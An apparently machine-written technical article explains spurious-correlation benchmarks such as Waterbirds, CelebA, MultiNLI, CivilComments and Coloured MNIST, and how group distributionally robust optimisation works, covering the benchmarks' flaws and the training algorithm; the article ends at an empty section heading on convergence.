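# Spurious correlation benchmarks and group distributionally robust optimisation: does protecting minority groups make neural networks robust to new distributions?

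## Spurious correlations, groups and distribution shift

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people later use the model. Neural networks readily learn such links. A network trained to classify birds from photographs may learn that gulls and ducks appear in front of water, and then misclassify a duck in a forest. Researchers measure this failure with benchmarks such as Waterbirds (birds pasted onto new backgrounds) and CelebA (celebrity faces), which report accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the loss on its worst group instead of the average loss. It raises accuracy on the rare examples in these benchmarks, but it is much less clear whether it also helps on data unlike anything in training.

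### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the procedure looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Only the average counts, so failing on every example of a rare kind adds little to it.

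Testing usually has the same weakness, because developers score the model on a held-back part of their own data. This data is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data, so it contains the same correlations at the same strength. A model that relies on one of these correlations will still score well. Data from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD).

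Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe each input as a set of core features, which determine the label, and a set of attributes, which do not. In a bird photograph, the bird is the core feature and the background is an attribute. An attribute is spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data. Each combination of a label and a value of that attribute is a group, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background give four groups. Minority groups are the groups, usually small, in which the correlation fails. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

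In the Waterbirds training set from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. To illustrate the definitions, suppose a classifier uses only the background, labelling every picture with water "waterbird" and every other picture "landbird".

| Group | Share of its class in training | Output | Accuracy |
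|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | waterbird | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | landbird | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | 95% | landbird | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | waterbird | 0% |

This classifier is right on 95% of test pictures when the groups appear in the same proportions as in training. Its accuracy is 95% within each class, so the ratio of waterbirds to landbirds does not affect the average. It gets every picture in both minority groups wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. If the tester balances the backgrounds within each class, as Sagawa and colleagues did for their test images, the same classifier's average accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance level.

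A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies on each group. If the model has accuracy a_g on group g, and group g makes up a share q_g of the test data, its overall accuracy is Σ q_g a_g. This sum can't be lower than the smallest a_g, whatever the shares are. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy the model can get on any mix of the same groups, as long as the pictures within each group don't change.

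Using the background is correct by the standard of ERM. Yang and colleagues apply Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into factors, one of which measures how strongly the attribute favours that label given the core features. With the proportions above, water is 19 times as likely behind a waterbird as behind a landbird (0.95 against 0.05). When a bird is blurred or half-hidden, a model that multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19 if there is water will make fewer errors on data like the training set than a model that ignores the background. If the backgrounds are balanced, the right multiplier is 1, and multiplying by 19 produces errors. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, so they use a spurious attribute when it is simpler to learn than the intended function, according to earlier findings cited by Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) in *Reassessing the Validity of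 Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*.

Statisticians use the word "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation without causation, which arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that use this meaning. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalise, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm. A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tidal range and moonlight correlate without either causing the other, but a model could still predict one from the other fairly well. Researchers who study group robustness are mostly concerned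 with generalisation, so a stable correlation like this one would worry them little.

### Early cases in language and medicine

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two large datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI, producing one of each kind for every premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's correctly, whereas always guessing the most common label scores around 35%. The workers' habits had made some words predictive of the label. A quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise, so "nobody", "no", "never"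 and "nothing" became signs of contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that received both the premise and the hypothesis. On SNLI, the best of them scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the remaining examples are harder for other reasons. The model was evidently using the premise too, since 72.7% is far above chance. But its overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it could do inference.

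The clues remain when language models replace the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write hypotheses from SNLI's instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers built on BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 86% to 96% accuracy on these hypotheses, against 72% on the human-written originals.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on new X-rays from both and from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it; chance is 0.5. A network trained on both hospitals' data scored 0.931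 on their combined test set and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any signs of disease. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner. This showed that the image revealed the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used that information, so they also ran a controlled experiment. They drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at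 5%. With equal rates, AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 on the external Indiana set. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases. Still, a stronger link between hospital and disease raised AUC on the combined set but not in Indiana, which is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

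New hospitals still cause problems, but the results are more mixed. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. The networks' ranking of patients, measured by AUC, largely held up. For one network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and, over a somewhat different list of findings, rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where the labels were cleaner. The cut-offs for flagging a patient did not transfer. At Stanford, the same network caught 0.8% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs), down from 42.4%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly reports much sharper falls in F1, a score that depends on the cut-off, than in AUC. A poor cut-off can result from different patients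 or different labelling, so a drop at a new hospital does not by itself prove that a model learned a spurious correlation.

AI safety researchers worry about the same fault, because a system can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal throughout training but diverges from it later. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on video-game levels where the coin it had to reach was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end.

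### Three kinds of distribution shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers several kinds of change, and a model can cope with one and fail under another. The training distribution is a mixture, P = Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g and α_g is that group's share.

The groups' shares of the data can change while everything else stays fixed. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts. The training data contains all the groups, and the test data contains them in different proportions. Balancing the backgrounds is one example, and a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land is an extreme one. By the weighted-average argument above, overall accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy under this kind of shift. This is the change that group DRO protects against.

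The pictures inside a group can also change, so that a new distribution Q_g replaces P_g. Waterbirds has 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, and the land in them is either bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. A later batch from the same group might have more pelicans and fewer gulls, or only bamboo forest, and the accuracy measured on the old pictures would no longer be a lower bound for the new ones. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) argue in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that minority groups are especially vulnerable to such shifts, because a handful of examples may represent the group badly, while group DRO treats each group's training distribution as reliable.

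The test data can also contain attributes or domains that are absent from the training data. A duck on a city street belongs to none of the four groups, and the training data does not determine what the background-only classifier will output for it. Koh and colleagues call tests on entirely new domains, such as an unseen hospital, domain generalisation. Yang and colleagues use the term attribute generalisation for unseen attributes and classify it as subpopulation shift, so a paper's terminology does not reliably show what it tested. In a milder version, a familiar attribute never occurs with some label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examines inference data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". The minority group there is empty, so a method that protects minority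 groups has no examples to work with.

The boundaries depend partly on labelling. A snowfield counts as a new background if the labels give the type of scene, but as a change within "land" if they give only land or water. Moving to a new hospital also tends to change the disease rate, the patients and the machines together, and it may leave a spurious correlation intact. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) with a chest drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes drains as a typical shortcut for models that detect the condition. A model that relies on drains could do well at hospital after hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues had already warned of this. So good accuracy in a new domain and good accuracy on a minority group do not guarantee each other.

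The standard benchmarks test models on known groups in new proportions. When Yang and colleagues sorted twelve datasets by the shifts they contain, only three included unseen attributes, and neither Waterbirds nor CelebA was among them. The central question about group DRO and the methods that followed it is whether success on such benchmarks extends to changes within groups and to unseen attributes.

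There is a decent argument that protecting minority groups should make a network robust to new distributions. If a network does better on waterbirds in forests because it has learned to use the bird, the improvement should carry over to a city street, where the bird looks much the same. But a network could reach the same worst-group accuracy by identifying the background, then applying one rule for birds on water and another for birds on land, each fitted to its training pictures. On a street, this network would have no rule to apply. Both networks could score 100% on all four groups in any proportions, so Waterbirds scores could not be used to distinguish them. Koh and colleagues, who list Waterbirds among the datasets with synthetic shifts, caution that robustness to such shifts need not transfer to those that arise in practice. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard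 vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

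## How the standard benchmarks were built, 2015 to 2021

Research on group DRO often uses five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments and Coloured MNIST. Researchers created Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST in 2019 to study spurious correlations, and chose how strong to make them. CelebA and MultiNLI were built for other purposes, and CivilComments consists of real online comments, so the correlations in these three were already in the data. This difference affects how to interpret a high worst-group accuracy.

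### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with the name of the species and a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the bird. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They sorted the species into two classes. Waterbirds are the seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and what they called waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird.
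2. They used the mask to cut each bird out of its original photograph.
3. They pasted the bird onto a scene from Places, a large dataset of scene photographs. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.
4. In the training set, they put 95% of each class on the matching background and the remaining 5% on the other one.
5. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on each background.

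They kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation. This gives 4,795 training, 1,199 validation and 5,794 test images. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list the size of each group:

| Group | Training | Validation |
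|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of the validation set to measure accuracy on the rare groups, but landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to one. At the training proportions, only about 13 of the 266 validation waterbirds would be on land, and each error would lower that group's accuracy by more than seven percentage points. The balanced set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each error lowers the group's accuracy by less than one point.

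Balancing creates a problem for average accuracy, because a plain average over the test images no longer estimates how well the model does on data like the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure the accuracy on each group and weight it by the group's share of the training data:

average accuracy = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water)

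A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and got everything else right would have a plain average accuracy of 88.9% on the validation images, but a reweighted average of 98.8%.

The main advantage of pasting is that the makers control which bird goes on which background, so if a model recognises waterbirds better on water than on land, the background is very likely the reason. They can also change the strength of the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues released code that lets other researchers choose different backgrounds and group sizes, and *AIM* (2025) describes a widely used version in which the correlation in training is 100%. The two minority groups are then empty, so the training images don't show whether the label refers to the bird or the background.

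Pasted images also look unnatural, which matters more for a model that has never seen any than for a network trained on thousands of them. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests multimodal language models without training them on Waterbirds, cautions that they may make mistakes on it because the images are synthetic rather than because of a spurious correlation.

### Defects in Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset labels some landbirds as waterbirds. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found the error and attributed it to similar species names. Jo and colleagues (2025) identify the species as the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds, so a text search through the species names probably caused the mistake.

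These three species out of 200 matter because the waterbird class is small. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the three supply roughly 180 of the 2,700 or so images labelled as waterbirds. A model that recognised every bird perfectly would score only about 93% on waterbirds on land, because calling a meadowlark in a forest a landbird would be counted as an error. A model that relies on the background would get credit for calling a meadowlark on a lake a waterbird.

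Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found a second fault in the backgrounds. Some Places scenes already contain birds, so an image labelled as a landbird can also show a waterbird. They removed these images by hand, corrected the species labels and released the result. On the corrected data, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published for the original. The 60% does not come from a new run under the same settings, so differences in training may explain part of the rise. In 2025, Jo and colleagues reported that group DRO reached 94.1% with corrected labels and 90.6% with the original ones. Many researchers still use the original version. Jo and colleagues, for example, mentioned the mislabelled birds in their 2026 paper but still tested on the standard dataset.

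The validation set is also better than a real user could expect. Developers normally set aside a random part of their training data for validation, which here would include about a dozen waterbirds on land. The benchmark supplies 133, more than twice as many as the training set contains. Researchers use these images to choose settings such as the length of training, and the choice is much more reliable with 133 examples than with a dozen. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged this advantage. They wanted stable settings to compare training methods fairly, and they expected tuning to be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

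Methods that train without group labels still require someone to know about the spurious correlation in advance. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which presents one such method, notes that it and many earlier ones need a validation set that either has group labels or resembles the shifted test data.

Every group in the test set also appears in training, which is the most important limitation for studying new distributions. The test backgrounds come from the same four types of scene, and the 2025 paper by Jo and colleagues shows that the waterbirds on land have a similar mix of species in the training, validation and test sets. The test images are therefore new photographs of species and scene types that also appear in training. Jo and colleagues warn that such splits can make models look more robust than they are. Later synthetic benchmarks, including Spawrious and UrbanCars, are harder.

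### CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs that Ziwei Liu and colleagues released in 2015 for research on recognising facial attributes. As *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) explains, it has 40 yes-or-no attributes, and the usual benchmark takes "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious attribute. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official split into training, validation and test images. The 2025 paper by Jo and colleagues gives the group sizes:

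| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Gender predicts blond hair in CelebA less well than background predicts bird type in Waterbirds. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. Because most people of either gender are not blond, a classifier given only gender would do best by always answering "not blond", which would be right on 85% of the training images but wrong on every blond person. A Waterbirds classifier given only the background can reach 95% accuracy by giving different answers for land and water. In CelebA, gender is useful mainly when hair colour is ambiguous. If the hair is dark blond, for example, a model could use gender to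 choose "blond" for a woman and "not blond" for a man.

Blond men are therefore at a disadvantage for two reasons. They belong to the rarer class, which makes up 15% of the training images, and men are less common than women within that class. Worst-group accuracy doesn't separate the two effects. Other differences may also contribute, for instance if blond men in these photographs tend to have shorter hair than blond women, which would leave less hair colour to see. Researchers can't put the same hair on a man and a woman in CelebA, whereas they could put the same gull on a lake or in a forest when building Waterbirds.

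The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, and researchers cannot generate more. If a model's true accuracy on this group is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. In a 2026 comparison by Jo and colleagues, six methods have worst-group accuracies between 89.3% and 91.0% on CelebA. For blond men, that range corresponds to about three photographs. Testing all the methods on the same photographs removes some of the noise, but a ranking this close is weak evidence of which method would do best on another sample.

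CelebA's validation set is closer to what a user would have, because blond men make up 0.9% of it, about the same as in training. However, a user usually wouldn't have the group labels.

Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark, even though it did well on their paper's statistical tests of benchmark validity. Its "gender" attribute is binary and records an outside annotator's judgement, and they argue that building a task on the attribute's association with hair colour reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. CelebA remains a standard benchmark in 2026.

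### MultiNLI and CivilComments

The MultiNLI benchmark uses the link between negation words and contradictions that Gururangan and colleagues had found. Sagawa and colleagues marked whether each hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining this attribute with the three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction) gives six groups. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

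Sagawa and colleagues also changed MultiNLI's split because they needed accuracies for each group. About 90% of the examples were in the original training set, and the official test labels were private, so researchers could only get an overall score from an online leaderboard. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the training set and the public development set, shuffled them, and assigned 50% to training, 20% to validation and 30% to testing. The new test set should contain about 900 entailments with a negation word, five times the number of blond men in CelebA's test set. Worst-group results are therefore less noisy on MultiNLI than on CelebA, but they aren't comparable with scores on MultiNLI's official split.

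The spurious attribute in MultiNLI, the presence of a negation word, is part of the sentence's meaning. The premise "The office was empty all day" implies "Nobody was in the office" but contradicts "Somebody was in the office". A robust model therefore has to use negation words correctly, whereas on Waterbirds it only has to ignore the background, since replacing a forest with a lake never turns a landbird into a waterbird. Bell and colleagues found that MultiNLI did not meet all their criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations. They criticise its adoption for this purpose and not the dataset itself, which its creators had not designed for such tests.

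CivilComments is a dataset of online comments for training models to detect toxicity. Koh and colleagues included a version in their WILDS collection, with 269,038 training, 45,180 validation and 133,782 test comments. The spurious attributes are mentions of eight identities. A model may learn that comments mentioning some of these identities are more often toxic, then flag harmless comments about the same people. The table gives the training counts from the 2026 paper by Jo and colleagues, with the share of toxic comments worked out from them:

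| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic | Toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 25,373 | 4,437 | 15% |
| Female | 31,282 | 4,962 | 14% |
| LGBTQ | 6,155 | 2,265 | 27% |
| Christian | 24,292 | 2,446 | 9% |
| Muslim | 10,829 | 3,125 | 22% |
| Other religion | 5,541 | 1,003 | 15% |
| Black | 6,785 | 3,111 | 31% |
| White | 12,016 | 4,682 | 28% |

The correlations are much weaker than in Waterbirds, and they differ between identities. Of the comments that mention Black people, 31% are toxic, more than three times the rate for comments that mention Christians. Toxic comments are the rarer class for every identity, so the dataset mixes class imbalance with spurious correlation, as CelebA does.

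Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups. These groups overlap, because a comment about Black women counts under both "Black" and "female". The counts in the table add up to 148,304, so at least 120,000 of the training comments mention none of the eight identities and belong to no group.

This weakens the usual guarantee of worst-group accuracy, which depends on every test example belonging to a group. A model could do well on all 16 groups but badly on comments that mention no identity or a particular pair of identities. Koh and colleagues also defined four coarser groups, by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions any identity. These groups cover every comment but do not distinguish between identities.

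### Coloured MNIST

Waterbirds weakens the spurious correlation at test time by balancing the backgrounds, and the test sets of CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments have roughly the same correlations as their training sets. Coloured MNIST reverses the correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it to test a training method of the same name, which looks for features whose relationship to the label stays the same across several training sets, called environments. The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, a classic dataset, and each goes through four steps:

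1. The digits 0 to 4 get the preliminary label 0, and the digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. With probability 0.25, the label flips. The result is the final label.
3. The colour code starts as a copy of the final label and then flips with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. The digit becomes red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

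The flipped labels make colour a better predictor in training than the digit itself:

| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In Coloured MNIST, no model that ignores colour can be expected to beat 75% accuracy, so ignoring colour means losing accuracy on the training distribution, about 10 points if the two training environments are equally large. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour instead, and in the original experiments it scored 17.1% on the test environment, far below chance. In Waterbirds, leaving the mislabelled birds aside, a model that looks only at the bird could in principle reach 100% in both training and testing, so it would lose nothing by ignoring the background.

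Several versions go by the same name. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses 30,000 images in each training environment, while *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses 25,000. Researchers who study group robustness often drop the environments. Jo and colleagues (2025), for example, use a single training set of 30,000 images, in which 80% of each class has that class's usual colour, and treat the four combinations of label and colour as groups. Their validation set balances the colours, and in their test set 90% of each class has the other colour.

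Reversing a correlation can be the same kind of shift as balancing it. The colour depends only on the final label and on chance, so among images with a given label, the red and green digits have the same mix of shapes. Each of the four groups therefore contains the same kind of image in training and in testing, and only the groups' shares change. Accuracy on the reversed test set is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy. A method that protects all four groups therefore also protects against the reversal.

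The original version is harder because the method receives environments instead of groups. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other, so any mixture of the two has a match rate between 80% and 90%. A method that guards against the worst mixture has no guarantee on a test set with a 10% match rate. *Invariant Risk Minimization* distinguishes robust learning, which covers interpolations between the training environments, from its own method, which aims to extrapolate beyond them. How the training data are divided can therefore determine whether the same test images fall within the range of shifts that a method protects against.

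## What group DRO computes, 2018 to 2019

Group DRO is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), an approach that Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace back to work by Scarf in 1958. DRO starts from a collection of distributions that the model might meet in use, the uncertainty set 𝒬, and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

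min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here E_Q is the expected loss when the examples come from Q. For any parameters θ, the inner maximum is the expected loss on the distribution in 𝒬 where the model does worst. The outer minimum is taken over θ, to make this worst-case loss as small as possible. The model's expected loss on a test distribution can't exceed the worst-case loss if that distribution belongs to 𝒬, but there is no such bound for distributions outside 𝒬, so it seems safest to make 𝒬 as wide as possible.

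### Why a wide uncertainty set fails

A common wide choice is the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the training distribution, measured by an f-divergence such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each training example can then gain or lose weight independently of the others, up to a limit on the total change.

Hu, Niu and colleagues proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, final version 2018) that this freedom defeats the purpose of optimising for the worst case in classification. If every error counts as a loss of 1 and every correct answer as 0, the worst distribution in the set moves as much weight as possible from the correct answers to the errors, and the amount it can move depends only on how common the errors are. The classifier that makes fewer errors on the training distribution therefore also has the lower worst-case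 error, at least until the worst case reaches 100%.

Suppose that, on Waterbirds, DRO uses an uncertainty set that allows the weight of any example to grow up to fivefold. A classifier that uses only the background is wrong on 5% of the training distribution, so its worst-case error is 25%. A classifier that ignores the background and misidentifies 6% of the birds in every group has a worst-case error of 30%. DRO would therefore select the background classifier, although balancing the backgrounds would raise its error to 50% and leave the other's at 6%.

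In practice, developers train on a smooth substitute for the error count, such as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Hu and colleagues showed that this doesn't solve the problem. They proved that, for models with a single output, any solution DRO reaches is also a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, but the goal of training is still the best classifier for the training distribution.

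Oren, Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem with text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They wanted a language model trained mostly on news to work well on restaurant reviews, which made up as little as 10% of the training data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new reviews, a model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32, and a model trained in the ordinary way on the mixture had 43. When they used DRO to minimise loss on the worst sufficiently large set of sentences, perplexity rose above 80. The hardest sentences in a corpus are often garbled, so the model had learned to predict text that no real test set would contain.

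### From arbitrary shifts to mixtures of groups

Both teams narrowed the uncertainty set by grouping examples. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the user sorts the training data into categories, for instance by class or by the time and place of collection. The proportions of the categories can change, but the data within each category stay the same. The user has to choose categories that reflect which shifts are likely, because an algorithm can't infer this from the training data.

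They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, guarding against changes in the proportions of the classes. On the Adult dataset, the error under the worst proportions in the set was 30.4% for ordinary training, 30.4% for DRO with freely weighted examples and 19.1% for DRO with categories. Error on the training distribution rose from 15.3% to 18.7%.

Oren and colleagues used an algorithm to sort sentences into ten topics and allowed any mixture of topics in which no topic exceeded a fixed multiple of its training share. When reviews made up 10% of the training data, this method cut perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

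Sagawa and colleagues kept the idea of fixed groups and removed the limit on how far their proportions could move. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

𝒬 = { Σ q_g P_g : every q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1 }

In this set of distributions, a group that makes up 1% of the training data can make up all of the test data, but with four groups the distribution can change in only three independent ways. Individual examples, such as a garbled sentence or an odd photograph, can't gain weight unless their whole group does.

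The set contains infinitely many mixtures, but only m of them matter, where m is the number of groups. Write L_g(θ) for the model's expected loss on group g. As with accuracy, the result on a mixture can't be worse than the result on the worst group, and giving that group all the weight reaches its loss exactly. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (or, if several groups tie, any mixture of those), and the objective becomes

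min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) state this equivalence as a proposition and conclude that allowing mixtures of the original groups makes the problem no harder.

In the earlier methods, the worst mixture may not be a single group, because these methods limit how much each group's share can grow. Suppose three topics make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the training text, and each share can grow at most fivefold. If the rarest topic has the highest loss, it can fill only half of the worst mixture, and the topic with the next highest loss fills the rest. The earlier methods allow the same set of mixtures as Sagawa and colleagues only if the cap is large enough for the rarest group to reach 100%. With 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images, the cap would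 have to allow that group's share to grow by a factor of about 86.

The groups' training shares no longer appear in the objective, so those 56 images count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. The model still trains on more than one group, because once the loss on the worst group falls far enough, another group becomes the worst. At the solution, two or more groups often have the same loss.

Group DRO compares raw losses, which is a weakness when some groups are inherently harder than others. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, consider a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Its loss will stay high whatever the model does, so group DRO will allow much worse performance on other groups for a small gain on the bad photographs. They recommend first training a model on each group alone and subtracting the loss it achieves from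 that group's loss, so that the objective compares how far each group is from its own best result. Oren and colleagues had already made a similar correction, because news is harder to predict than reviews and their model otherwise concentrated almost entirely on news. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the average of the k highest group losses, which limits the influence of one outlying group. The standard objective has no such correction, so it suits Waterbirds, where a bird is in principle recognisable on any background, better than data whose groups differ in label noise.

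### The training algorithm

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset before each update would be too slow for a large network. Sagawa and colleagues use an online algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates the weights and the network together. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw an example (x, y) from it.
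2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the network's current loss on the example and η_q is a step size. This is an exponentiated gradient step.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move the network's parameters against the gradient of the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

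The algorithm needs a group label for every training example. The network never receives this label as an input, so it can make predictions on test images that have no group labels.

A simplified update shows how the weights behave. Suppose that all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, that the step size η_q is 0.5, and that all the weights change at once instead of one per step. The losses here are invented:

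| Group | Loss | Multiplier | Weight after one update | Weight after ten updates at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 1.49 | 0.26 | 0.029 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.37 | 0.969 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

For waterbirds on land, 0.25 × exp(0.5 × 1.5) is about 0.53. Dividing this by 1.43, the sum of the four products, gives the new weight of 0.37. If their gradients are the same size, an image from this group now moves the parameters about twice as far as an image of a landbird on land.

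If the losses never changed, nearly all the weight would end up on the worst group, as the objective requires. In practice, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, so its multiplier shrinks and the other groups' weights catch up. Apart from the division in the third part, each weight grows exponentially with the sum of the losses recorded for its group so far, so one unlucky example can't overturn the ranking if the step size is small.

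The gradual change was the main improvement on the algorithm by Oren and colleagues. At every step, that algorithm sorts the topics by their past average loss, gives the worst ones as much weight as the cap allows, and gives the others almost none. A small change in the ranking can therefore sharply change a topic's weight. Oren and colleagues had to add a minimum weight and a moving average of past losses to make training reliable, and Sagawa and colleagues still found the method unstable in some settings. Their own version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data, because both spend most of the time computing the network's loss and gradient.

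### Convergence, and what the proof leaves out

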